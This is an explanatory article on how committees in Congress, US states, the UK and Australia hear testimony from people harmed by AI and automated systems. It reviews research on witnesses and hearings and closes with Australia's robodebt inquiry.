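# How testimony from people harmed by AI shapes legislation in committee

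## How committees hear witnesses and amend bills

Legislative committees are small groups of lawmakers who work out the details of a bill, usually questioning witnesses before they settle its wording. Since 2023 the witnesses on artificial intelligence (AI) have included parents who blame chatbots for a child's suicide, people who found their faces in AI-made sexual images, and people whom automated systems wrongly accused. Lawmakers often credit such witnesses when they announce a bill. The testimony's effect on the law is harder to establish, because witnesses do not draft the bills and other people are pressing the same lawmakers at the same time.

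A harmed party is a person injured by an AI or automated system, or a close relative who speaks about that injury. If a bank's fraud-detection program freezes a bus driver's account by mistake, and he misses his rent and is evicted, he is a harmed party. So is his daughter if she tells a committee about the eviction. The bank's compliance officer is not a harmed party, even if she knows the program well.

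### The path of a bill through Congress

Both chambers of the US Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, must pass the same text before the president can sign it. People harmed by AI have few formal opportunities to take part in this process.

| Stage | What lawmakers do | What a harmed party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A member files the bill | Nothing formal |
| Referral | The chamber sends the bill to the committee that covers its subject | Nothing formal |
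| Hearing | The committee questions witnesses | Speak, if the committee issues an invitation; otherwise send a statement, which the committee may print, or watch |
| Markup | Committee members amend the bill and vote on it | Watch |
| Committee report | The committee sends the bill and its recommended changes to the full chamber | Read it |
| Floor vote | The full chamber debates and votes | Watch |
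| Other chamber | Members accept the text, change it or ignore it | Speak, if a committee there holds its own hearing and issues an invitation |
| President | The president signs or vetoes | Nothing formal |

Few bills reach the later steps in this table. A committee receives many more bills in a two-year Congress than it can study, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan office that does research for lawmakers. The chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing, a markup or both. A bill can also go forward without a hearing.

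Committees collect evidence at hearings and change the text of bills at markups. At a markup, usually without witnesses, members offer amendments, vote on each, and then vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The chair normally picks the starting text, which may be the bill as introduced or a new draft, and a single amendment can replace all of it. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to pass that final vote, so much of the bargaining happens earlier and in private.

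People harmed by AI may attend a markup, and their presence may influence members, but they do not get to speak. On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or self-harm watched the vote, according to the office of the bill's sponsor, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

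The committee's amendments are only recommendations to the full chamber. They often survive in the House because most bills reach the floor under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Senators have more room to amend or delay a bill, and ending debate usually takes 60 of their 100 votes. A clause that a parent won in committee can also be lost when the two chambers settle their differences. In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package of child-safety bills that also covered AI chatbots. Senators wanted companies to have a legal duty to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, but the House had passed a version without that duty in June (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

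### Who gets to speak

A witness needs an invitation to testify before a committee of Congress, and committee staff often interview candidates before issuing one, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The chair and the ranking member, the minority party's leader on the committee, have most of the say over who is invited and usually negotiate the list informally. Committees generally seek a range of views but may invite only one side.

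As a fallback, a majority of the minority party's members on a House or Senate committee can demand a day of hearings with their own witnesses (the Senate Appropriations Committee is exempt). They seldom do, but the Congressional Research Service's guide to the rule, *House Committee Hearings* (2025), describes it as a "backstop" that makes the majority more willing to accept the witnesses the minority suggests. In the House, the chair still sets the date, and the majority decides which testimony is relevant.

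Ban, Park and You (2025) argue in *How Congress Gathers Information* that legislators choose witnesses who suit their goals. The people invited to testify about harm may therefore not be representative of everyone harmed. Suppose the bank's program froze ten thousand accounts, most of them belonging to recent immigrants who send money abroad, and the committee heard three people, all of them homeowners with lawyers. Their testimony could be entirely true and still give the committee a wrong picture of who was harmed and what would help them.

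An invited witness prepares a written statement and an oral summary of it. The written statement can be any length in most Senate committees and normally goes to the committee at least a day ahead. The oral summary customarily lasts about five minutes. The House's formal five-minute rule instead limits how long each member can question a witness. For the oral summary, House rules call only for "brief summaries", according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

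House witnesses who do not represent a government must also disclose related federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and any position as a director or officer of an organization with an interest in the subject. The rule does not require them to disclose private lawsuits, so a parent can testify about a chatbot company without disclosing that they are suing it. A parent who runs a foundation on the issue would have to disclose that position.

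Members then ask questions, usually alternating between the parties. Staff often draft the questions, and members can send more in writing after the hearing. Some members use their questions to make speeches. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, used transcripts of 16,130 hearings to train software to guess a questioner's party from the words of the question alone. It was right 59 percent of the time, modestly better than always guessing the larger party, and more than 70 percent of the time in some committees. Harmed people who expect neutral questions about the facts may instead be asked to agree with a senator's position.

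People left off the witness list can still write to the committee, which may print their letters and testimony, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) guide to witness testimony. A printed letter is much weaker than an appearance because members don't have to respond to it and it isn't filmed.

### When a company declines

Most people gladly accept an invitation to testify before Congress, but technology executives often decline. One option for the committee is to hold the hearing without them, as a Senate subcommittee did for its September 2025 hearing on chatbots after Meta and other companies declined, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*.

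A committee can also compel testimony with a subpoena, a legal order to appear. Some committees let the chair and ranking member issue one together, and others require a majority vote. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks a contempt vote and a referral to federal prosecutors. The heads of X, Snap and Discord testified on child exploitation in January 2024 only under subpoena, after weeks of refusals. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce January 2024 Hearing with Five Big Tech CEOs* reports that US marshals tried to serve the order at Discord's office.

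Chairs can also accept lower-ranking witnesses than they first invited. In May 2026 Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the same committee, invited the heads of Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok to a June hearing, according to Roll Call's *Social media CEOs called to Senate Judiciary hearing* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai reportedly spared from tough Senate hearing* reports, citing Politico's sources, that Grassley later agreed to hear lower-level executives from Meta and Google in return for the Trump administration's support for his own child-safety bills.

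The minority party has much less leverage over witnesses. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath in August 2026, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange it. The Democrats could only request answers to the 23 questions they sent OpenAI.

City governments can have stronger tools for summoning witnesses than a congressional minority. The speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, invited five AI companies to a hearing on October 5, 2026. Meta agreed at once. Google and Anthropic declined, and Menin authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to appear over the weekend before the subpoenas were due. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, did not answer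 and got a subpoena, which the council can ask a state court to enforce. People harmed by AI have no comparable power, since nobody outside the committee can compel it to hear them.

### Open testimony and the British system

Many US states let people testify without an invitation. Colorado's constitution requires a hearing for every bill, and anyone may register to testify in person, by video or in writing (Burger 2026, *Public Participation in Legislative Process*). Speakers should plan for less than three minutes. The committee that hears them also considers amendments and votes on the bill, so the time between testimony and changes to the bill is far shorter than in Congress.

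Committee chairs control most of the limits on public testimony. In Colorado, they can cut testimony short when the list of speakers is long. Video testimony there is generally for people in the state, so a bereaved parent from elsewhere needs the chair's permission to testify by video. In Washington State, "Anyone can testify", but most meetings last no more than two hours and cover several subjects. The Washington State Legislature's *How to testify at a committee meeting* advises people with similar stories to coordinate and not repeat one another. That is sensible for a short meeting, but it hides how many people were harmed, because forty people with the same injury may send two speakers. Arizona has no law or legislative rule that guarantees public comment, and committees have heard fewer speakers in recent sessions, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

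Open testimony also has a representativeness problem, because witnesses select themselves instead of being chosen by the committee. This favors people who heard about the bill in time, can leave work, and will put up with strangers sharing clips of them online.

In the UK parliament, the committees that investigate a subject are separate from those that amend bills. A select committee is a standing group of members that chooses a subject, collects written and oral evidence and publishes a report, to which the government is expected to reply. In the House of Commons, bills are usually amended by a public bill committee, which the House sets up for one bill and dissolves afterwards. This committee may hear briefly from witnesses it selects before it goes through the clauses. A person harmed by AI may therefore persuade a select committee years before any bill exists, and the members who later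 vote on the clauses may never have heard the testimony.

### Four checks of influence

The agenda effect of testimony is its effect on which problems legislators take up, whether or not they change the law. If no state senator had thought about frozen bank accounts before the bus driver spoke, and six bills on the subject appeared the next month, his testimony had an agenda effect even if all six failed.

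A bill can also pass but have little effect. Capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules towards its own interest and away from the public's, through expertise and access as well as money. Suppose the banks persuade the committee to define a "freeze" as a hold of more than ninety days, when their software never holds an account for more than sixty. The law would carry the driver's name, but the banks would not have to change anything.

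Four checks help to judge whether testimony influenced a law, and each can mislead when used alone.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If the sponsor introduced the bill before the hearing, the testimony did not inspire it, though it may have sped it up. A change made after a hearing is only weak evidence that the testimony caused it, because chairs often schedule hearings to draw attention to a bill they already mean to advance. Witnesses can also influence a bill before the hearing, when staff interview them or read their written statements, so a clause written before the hearing may still be partly based on their accounts.

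A more demanding check is to compare the bill's text before and after the testimony. The best sign of influence is a provision that a witness asked for and that appears only in the later draft. But committees often combine all their amendments into one substitute text, which hides who wanted each change, and the same provision may already be in another state's law or a lobbyist's memo. The comparison also has to include the final law, because the other chamber can remove provisions.

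Legislators' own accounts of what prompted them are also evidence. Two days after the September 2025 hearing, Josh Hawley sent AI companies document demands that referred to the parents' testimony, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). This is good evidence of the connection Hawley wanted the public to make, and somewhat weaker evidence of what moved him. Politicians gain by thanking a grieving parent and seldom thank a trade association, so they will tend to credit harmed people publicly, regardless of who persuaded them.

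Lawsuits, press coverage and lobbying can also explain what lawmakers do. Josh Hawley's office announced an investigation of Meta's chatbots in August 2025, a day after the senator reacted to press reports about the company's internal rules and a month before the parents testified. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* likewise described lawmakers from both parties as responding partly to news coverage, with lawsuits over young people's suicides in the background. Lobbying tends to work against new protections. Meta reportedly asked Congress for immunity from child-harm lawsuits as part of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill about social media (Mion, 2026, *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children*). Such requests may explain why a protection disappears from a bill, but a match between the final text and a request, whether from a lobbyist or a parent, does not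 prove that the request caused the change.

Rival explanations for an amendment are hard to rule out because private meetings leave little public record. They are also hard to separate from the testimony, since a reporter may find a family through a lawsuit, and a committee may then find the family through the reporter's article.

Suppose the bus driver asks that banks telephone customers before they freeze an account. The committee adds this requirement to the bill during markup, and the sponsor thanks him by name. Suppose also that the largest bank had accepted the same duty in a court settlement two months earlier, and its lobbyists wanted competitors to bear the same cost. The clause probably came from the settlement, though the driver may still be the reason the committee met.

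## What research on committees found before the AI hearings

It is hard to trace a clause in a bill to one witness, so political scientists have mostly studied what hearing records show, such as whom committees invite and at what stage. Hardly any of this work is about AI, and little of it looks specifically at people who were harmed. But it gives a baseline for judging the AI hearings, because it covers decades when private individuals rarely spoke to Congress.

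### Who testifies before Congress

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) has the largest count. It covers 74,082 House, Senate and joint committee hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts their 755,540 witnesses into 18 types by the organization each one came from.

| Type of witness | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency officials | 24.98 | Department of Defense |
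| State and local government | 10.56 | A mayor |
| Congress and its own offices | 9.81 | Congressional Budget Office |
| Membership associations | 9.44 | Veterans of Foreign Wars |
| Corporations | 8.85 | Ford |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.45 | MIT |
| Nonprofits | 7.52 | Environmental Defense Fund |
| Trade associations | 6.48 | Chamber of Commerce |
| Private citizens | 2.77 | A resident |
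| Labor unions | 2.29 | AFL-CIO |
| Health care | 1.66 | American Hospital Association |
| Agriculture | 1.64 | American Farm Bureau |
| Lawyers and lobbyists | 1.33 | American Bar Association |
| Native American | 1.24 | National Congress of American Indians |
| Schools | 1.06 | A superintendent |
| Courts | 0.94 | A district court |
| Religious | 0.60 | US Catholic Conference |
| International | 0.39 | World Bank |

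In this scheme, private citizens are witnesses who represented no organization. About 20,000 of them testified over the whole period, or a little more than one for every four hearings. Corporations and trade associations together sent more than five times as many witnesses. The shares leave out 23,519 witnesses whose records gave only a name. Some of those were presumably private citizens, but even if all of them were, the citizens' share would stay under 6 percent.

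Ban and colleagues did not count harmed people separately, and the citizen category is a poor substitute. It would exclude a mother who set up a charity after her son's death, because she would count as a nonprofit witness, but include a homeowner who came to complain about a new highway.

The number of witnesses testifying in Congress also fell, and by the end of the period it was about a fifth of its late-1970s level. House committees heard the most witnesses, 29,665, in the Congress of 1977 to 1979. Ban and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline, including a 1995 reform that abolished many subcommittees and the growing time members spend raising money.

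The mix of witnesses depends heavily on the committee. Federal officials dominate hearings on the armed forces, foreign affairs and veterans. Business witnesses are more prominent before committees such as Agriculture, Banking, and Energy and Commerce. Energy and Commerce handles many of the House's bills on technology companies, so people who have been harmed and want rules for those companies often have to persuade a committee that is used to hearing from business.

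Who testifies also depends on whether the hearing is about a specific bill or a subject in general. Ban and colleagues compared about 31,000 House hearings, adjusting for the committee, the subject and the period. Hearings on a bill had about two more witnesses, against an average of just under ten, and the witnesses came from a wider range of organizations. The share of federal officials was 7.6 percentage points lower, and the share from think tanks and universities was 1.9 points lower. The share from membership associations was 3.1 points higher, and the share from trade associations was 1.9 points higher.

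Ban and colleagues explain this by what the chair needs at each stage. Before there is a bill, the chair has no position to defend and can ask experts what would work. Once there is a bill, the chair wants to hear from the groups it would affect, to find out how much support it has and to show that support to others. If this is right, committees will tend to call harmed parties late, to build support for a bill that staff have already written. But this is an inference from the results for other affected groups, because the published comparison doesn't report private citizens separately.

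Which party controlled the House affected the mix of witnesses less than whether the president belonged to the other party. Under Democratic majorities, the share of witnesses from unions was about 0.3 percentage points higher and the share from trade associations 1.2 points lower, with no clear change in the number of witnesses or the variety of organizations. Under divided government, the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 points, while think tanks and universities gained about two points and Congress's own offices about one. These shifts appeared almost entirely on subjects the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses.

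*Hearings on the Hill*, a 2024 book by Ban and colleagues, describes a dilemma for the majority when the president is from the other party. Keeping the president's officials off the witness list gives the committee more control over the bill, but those officials know the most about how a law would work in practice. Committees partly replace that expertise by calling academics and Congress's own analysts.

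The book's other main theme is staff. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise committees on new technologies, and the new Republican majority in the House defunded it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, with the other committees before and after the closure. Invitations to witnesses from think tanks and universities dropped by at least 24 percent at the two committees.

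Committees called fewer outside experts after losing their in-house ones, even though they had more reason to call them. Ban and colleagues point out that the Republicans cut committee staff at the same time, and finding and preparing a technical witness takes a lot of staff work. A harmed person who arrives with a lawyer or an advocacy group takes less, which may favor such witnesses when staff are stretched, though none of these studies tested that.

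### How researchers score a personal story

Ban and colleagues also tried to measure what witnesses contribute. They used the political scientist Kevin Esterling's distinction between analytical information, meaning statements about a policy that evidence could prove false, and "experiential" talk about a person's own life. Private citizens scored near the bottom on analytical information, but because of how the score works, this doesn't show that harmed parties teach committees little.

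Ban and colleagues scored testimony before House committees from 1997 to 2016 by the share of a witness's words that belong to a list of 134 word stems and symbols, such as "cost", "data", "percent" and the dollar sign. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups scored lowest. Federal officials scored 1.7 percentage points higher than private citizens, a difference of about 32 listed words in testimony of average length (1,923 words).

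To check the score, two student assistants each read 500 pairs of paragraphs and picked the more analytical paragraph in each pair. Their choices correlated with the score at 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing averages across large groups, which is all Ban and colleagues use the score for, but it can be badly wrong about a single statement. *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?*, the article's appendix, lists the highest-scoring statements of any length. One of the top three is the unfinished sentence "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs".

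The score can also miss facts. Suppose the bus driver tells the committee, "The bank froze my account on a Tuesday, and by April I had lost my home." Bank and court records could confirm or refute both claims, but the sentence scores zero because it contains none of the 134 stems. The definition the assistants used has the same weakness, because it groups experience with opinion and contrasts both with verifiable fact.

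In a second analysis, reported in the appendix, Ban and colleagues used software to sort testimony from health hearings into 20 topics. They gave the label "Experiential" to a topic with words such as "went", "told", "doctor" and "night", then dropped it as junk along with two other topics made up of everyday words. This was reasonable, because they were comparing the subjects that different witnesses talked about and words like these turn up in any subject, but it also removed much of what a patient would say about being ill.

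The low score for citizens seems fair in one narrow respect, because someone who describes an injury usually can't say how common it is or what a rule against it would cost, and the people drafting a bill need to know both. Esterling thinks talk about personal experience is useful in a different way, because it helps politicians understand and connect with the people they represent.

According to *Hearings on the Hill*, witnesses give more analytical testimony when more members attend and speak, and less when the committee is more polarized.

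### What hearings are for

Political scientists disagree about why committees hold hearings, and the answer affects what a harmed party can hope to achieve by testifying. One long-standing view is that committees exist to collect information. In *Collective Decision Making And Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argued that specialized committees can be an efficient way for a legislature to obtain information that is hard to get. On this view, a chamber may sensibly limit its own power to amend a committee's bills, because that gives committee members a reason to gather the information.

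Committee members often don't look persuaded by anything they hear. Diermeier and Feddersen (1998) accept this in *Information and Congressional Hearings*, but argue that hearings may inform the rest of the chamber even if they teach the committee nothing. Their result holds even for a committee whose members want something very different from what most of the chamber wants, provided that hearings are costly and somewhat informative in themselves.

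A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a committee wants a law against freezing bank accounts whether or not wrongful freezes are common, while the floor wants the law only if they are. The committee has investigated and knows whether they are common, but the floor doesn't know and has no reason to take the committee's word for it. Passing the law is worth 10 points to the committee, and holding a hearing takes away 4 points. If wrongful freezes are common, nothing at the hearing will contradict the committee. If they are rare, there is a 70% chance that the banks' evidence will show this and the bill will fail.

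- **If freezes are common,** the hearing succeeds for certain. The committee gains 10, pays 4 and comes out 6 ahead, so it holds the hearing.
- **If freezes are rare,** the bill survives only three times in ten. The committee gains 3 on average, pays 4 and comes out 1 behind, so it doesn't bother.

The floor can conclude that wrongful freezes are common if the committee holds a hearing and rare if it doesn't, so the decision itself informs the floor. The committee also has a reason to investigate, because it gains by knowing whether wrongful freezes are common. Diermeier and Feddersen reach both conclusions in general form.

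The result weakens if either condition changes. If the committee lost only 2 points by holding a hearing, it would gain overall from holding one even when freezes were rare, so the floor could no longer learn anything from the decision to hold it. The floor could still learn from the banks' evidence. But if the chair also invited only people whose accounts the banks had frozen, that evidence would be missing too, and the hearing would look the same whether freezes were common or rare.

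Testimony from harmed people can show only so much on its own, because a determined staff could probably find three victims whether the committee's case was strong or weak. The full chamber learns more when someone at the same hearing has both the knowledge and the motive to challenge that case, but members are understandably reluctant to challenge a grieving parent.

Hearings can also send a message outside Congress. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* models a committee bargaining with a federal agency that doesn't know how far the committee will go. By holding a hearing, members can show they are determined enough to draft and pass a bill overruling the agency. In one kind of outcome the agency can partly tell determined committees from the rest, but in another all committees behave alike and it can't. The model concerns agencies, but companies are in a similar position when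 they decide whether to change a product before a law forces them to.

Another explanation is that committees use hearings to expand their territory. Chamber rules largely fix which committee may handle a bill, but committees have much more freedom to choose subjects for hearings without one. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, studied every committee hearing from 1945 to 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, and interviewed committee staff. They found that ambitious chairs used hearings without bills to redefine issues and move into other committees' territory. A chair who did this could claim the issue for the future or push a reluctant rival committee into acting.

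King (1994) studied House Commerce Committee hearings from 1947 to 1990 and found that committees gained jurisdiction gradually, through precedents about which committee received which bill. Formal rule changes contributed much less. If this is right, how a harmed person describes an injury may help determine which committee writes the law. A parent who describes a chatbot as a defective product would support sending a bill to a commerce committee, while one who describes it as a predator would support sending it to a judiciary committee. The Senate's commerce and judiciary committees both approved chatbot bills in 2026.

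Ban and colleagues explain hearings held without a bill differently from Talbert and colleagues. They argue that committees hold these hearings mostly to learn, because more experts testify at them. But a chair who wants to show that a new issue belongs to their committee would also invite experts. The four issues that Talbert and colleagues chose include some famous policy fights, so their findings may overstate how often chairs behave this way. Many chairs are probably trying both to learn and to claim the issue.

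One account is that members use hearings to posture. Park's *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* (2017) presents a formal model in which a chair who wants to posture invites an advocate as a witness. Whether the chair does so depends on how much the members disagree, what they gain politically, how much power the chair has over the witness list, and what the full chamber wants.

Grandstanding is harder to measure because it overlaps with ordinary decency. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) includes the instructions researchers use to rate speeches at hearings. Speech counts as opinionated or grandstanding if the speaker denounces or praises a person or institution, takes a position on a policy, or asks a question only to embarrass a witness. It counts as information-seeking if the speaker describes a situation objectively or asks a witness about facts or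 expert opinion. If a senator tells a mother that she is brave and that the company behaved shamefully, both remarks count as opinionated or grandstanding, even if they are true and sincere.

No single account seems to fit every subject. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) examined nearly 22,000 committee hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that the quality of the information committees obtained declined rapidly on some issues and much less on others. These data, like those of Ban and colleagues, end before the hearings on generative AI that Leach studied.

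### Who gives evidence to UK select committees

British select committees don't amend bills, so they have less need to build support for a bill's wording, but their witnesses are still far from a cross-section of the public. For *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, Geddes (2018) built a database of the 3,225 witnesses who appeared at 1,238 sessions in the 2013–14 parliamentary session, spent 14 weeks observing in the committee office and interviewed members, chairs and staff in 43 interviews. Three-quarters of the witnesses were men, and most came from London and the south of England. The committees relied on charities, campaign groups, businesses, trade associations and professional associations.

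An official count found a somewhat higher share of women. The Liaison Committee, made up of the select committee chairs, found that 33 percent of witnesses over one year were women, according to Bates in *MPs call for more female witnesses to give evidence before select committees*. Sex gets counted partly because it is easy to record, but these counts don't measure whether committees hear from the people a policy has hurt.

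When Geddes asked people inside Parliament what the sessions were for, Members of Parliament (MPs) said they used them to learn about a subject. Geddes also noticed some MPs practicing points they would later make in the main chamber. A committee official gave a more modest reason for hearing from people who were unhappy with a policy, one that applied even if the policy didn't change. The official said they might well stay unhappy, but the committee had at least let them say what they thought.

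Select committees win changes, but mostly small ones. Geddes cites research by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell on seven committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted 40 percent of the committees' recommendations. It accepted 55 percent of those that called for a small change and 14 percent of those that called for a large one.

The most useful European finding for harmed parties concerns how committees get their witnesses. *Who Gives Evidence to Parliamentary Committees?* (Pedersen, Halpin and Rasmussen, 2015) tests the seemingly obvious expectation that letting anyone speak brings in more ordinary people than inviting selected witnesses. It covers more than 20,000 contacts between committees and outsiders over one year in the UK, Denmark and the Netherlands. It measures how varied the participating people and organizations were, and how concentrated the evidence was among a few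 of them. Evidence is concentrated if, for instance, 3 percent of participants supply 25 percent of it.

When committees invited participants, they heard from a more varied group, including some who were less active in politics, and a few participants supplied a smaller share of the evidence. However, the committees heard much less evidence overall.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the result to who has a reason to take part. Interest groups want to influence policy, but they also have to show their members that they are active, so they respond to open calls even when they have little chance of winning. Professional lobbyists follow the political calendar and know when to write in. People with jobs and no lobbyist don't follow the calendar or know when to write in, and may appear only if a committee seeks them out.

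This complicates the case for the open testimony that many US states allow. But the forms of contact the study compared included written evidence. American committees also choose their witnesses under different pressures from European committees, and may invite only one side.

Geddes returned to Parliament on a 12-month fellowship in 2021 and 2022 and reported the results in *Good Evidence* (2023). The University of Edinburgh's summary describes a growing emphasis in British committees on witnesses' lived experience and on how well witnesses represent wider society. Committee staff were also struggling with the growing volume of evidence.

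*What does evidence mean to MPs and officials in the UK* (PSA Parliaments, 2020) reports that many people involved in hearings see them as a "theatrical performance". Even witnesses describing their lived experience therefore have to present themselves in ways that suit a political audience. Staff who know this will be tempted to pick the most fluent speaker among the people harmed, who may not be the most typical.

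### Named victims and statistics

Laws named after victims are the clearest sign that one person's story can put an issue on the legislative agenda and lead to a law. In 1994 a neighbor with previous convictions for sexual offenses murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. About three months later the state enacted Megan's Law, which requires the authorities to tell communities about certain sex offenders living nearby. Congress passed a federal version in 1996.

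The law's results were much less impressive. Zgoba and colleagues (2008), in a study also called *Megan's Law*, examined sexual offense rates in New Jersey's counties over 21 years and the records of 550 sex offenders released between 1990 and 2000. They found no demonstrable effect on reoffending or on the number of victims. One state's records can't settle whether such laws ever work, and many offenses are never reported to the police. But the study is a good reason to judge a named law separately from the story behind it.

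Megan's Law is also an imperfect guide to AI bills. Convicted sex offenders had no trade association and no allies in the legislature, so the bill met little organized resistance. A bill on chatbots or automated hiring affects companies that can hire lobbyists, propose amendments and go to court. A moving witness may get both kinds of bill onto the agenda equally fast, but it will be much harder to keep an AI bill's wording intact.

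The identifiable victim effect may explain why one story can have so much influence. It is the tendency to give more help to one specific person than to a larger number of people described by statistics. In the best-known demonstration, by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (*Sympathy and callousness*, 2007), people who had just earned five dollars could donate some of it to a hunger charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third group read both Rokia's story and the statistics and gave $1.43.

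If the third result held for committees, a hearing that paired a bereaved mother with an epidemiologist would move members less than the mother's testimony alone, even though the pair would give them more information.

Later work gives much less reason to worry. Lee and Feeley (*The identifiable victim effect*, 2016) pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping, which accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the differences in how much people helped. The effect was stronger in some cases, such as when people saw a photograph of a single child in poverty.

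Even 0.05 may be too high. Maier, Wong and Feldman (*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, 2023) reanalyzed the pooled results and found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals print positive findings more readily than negative ones. They then repeated the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The comparison is imperfect because their participants made hypothetical donations, while the original ones gave real money. Still, the 2007 result is not well enough established to explain a vote in Congress.

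The failed replication doesn't show that personal testimony has no effect on legislators either, because they decide differently from donors. A donor decides once, alone and within minutes, whether to help the person in the story. A committee member works on a bill for months, hears from lobbyists and staff, knows that reporters and voters are watching, and is choosing a rule that will usually come too late to help the witness. Even senators who are unmoved by the testimony may see a political risk in voting against a bill while a dead child's parents sit in the room, and an experiment on private donations can't measure that.

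## Victims of automated government decisions, 2016–2024

Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, legislators in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States had already dealt with people harmed by automated government systems. Complaints about software in private hiring, housing and insurance reached committees later. As with Megan's Law, companies had fairly little at stake in the government cases. The victims won inquiries and compensation, but rarely a law about the software.

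### Robodebt in Australia

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, pays many benefits every fortnight and reduces them as a person's income rises. It has long compared the income people report with their tax records to find overpayments. When the two didn't match, staff used to contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for dates and earnings. In 2016 the government replaced most of this checking with software that sent letters automatically. People then had to prove their past earnings on a website, sometimes as far back as 2010. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to between 10,000 and 20,000 a week, according to *Data matching*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report. Australians called the scheme robodebt.

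Most of the false debts came from income averaging. Tax records showed Centrelink a person's income for the year, but often not when they earned it. If the person didn't supply fortnightly figures, the software divided the annual figure by 26, as though they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income, reaching zero at $1,000. A student has no income for the first half of the year and correctly collects the benefit. She then leaves her course, earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year and correctly claims nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

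| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $0 | $2,000 |
| Correct benefit | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit she collected | $500 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit on averaged income | $0 | $0 |
| Supposed overpayment | $500 | $0 |

Centrelink would demand that the student repay all 13 payments, or $6,500, though she owes nothing. The error tends to hurt people with uneven earnings because a benefit can't fall below zero. In each fortnight she worked, her first $1,000 had already reduced her benefit to zero, so the second $1,000 made no difference. Averaging moves that second $1,000 into a fortnight when she had no work, where it cancels a payment she was entitled to.

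A man named Michael described a very similar experience to the Senate committee in Brisbane. He had earned about $26,000 in a year and claimed benefits for only three months of it. The website asked him to confirm the annual figure, which was correct, so he did. Within ten seconds he received a decision that put his income at $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The department first said he owed $3,000, then reduced this to $50 after a review. Michael told the senators that a staff member could have caught the mistake in ten seconds.

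At least 200,000 people received letters or debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to *Introduction and background*, a chapter of the Australian parliamentary committee's report. Over the scheme's life, from July 2015 to November 2019, the government claimed $1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported.

Critics and the department disagreed at the time about how often the software was wrong. About one in five people who got a first letter explained the discrepancy and owed nothing, which critics called a 20 percent error rate. The department replied that it was only asking a question in the letters. The Australian Council of Social Service, which speaks for welfare charities, pointed out that nobody knew how many of the other 80 percent owed the money, since some people paid without checking. In 2009–10, when staff still checked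 the discrepancies, about 25.5 percent led to no debt. The lower figure under the new system may mean that some people who owed nothing failed to prove it, though the two groups may also have differed.

The press began reporting on the letters in December 2016, and on February 8, 2017, the Senate asked its Community Affairs References Committee to investigate. The committee held nine hearings around the country. At every hearing but the first, members of the public could make a short statement, publicly or privately, and the committee used only their first names. It also received 156 submissions and more than 1,400 emails from individuals.

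Some people had good reason to keep their names private. After Andie Fox published an article criticizing the program, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, gave a newspaper company details of her dealings with Centrelink. The federal police concluded that this broke no federal law. The Victorian Council of Social Service told the committee about a woman with a false debt who would not let the council describe her case, even anonymously. The people who spoke were therefore probably braver, or less dependent on Centrelink, than many of those who didn't.

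In its June 2017 report, the committee asked the government to suspend the program, recalculate every averaged debt from employers' records and return responsibility for checking to staff (Parliament of Australia, *Conclusions and recommendations*). These requests closely matched the complaints of Michael and others. The committee also wrote that the personal accounts were "instrumental to understanding how purported debts had been calculated". Michael's testimony combined experience and analysis, which political scientists often separate, because he had seen the software's working on his own screen.

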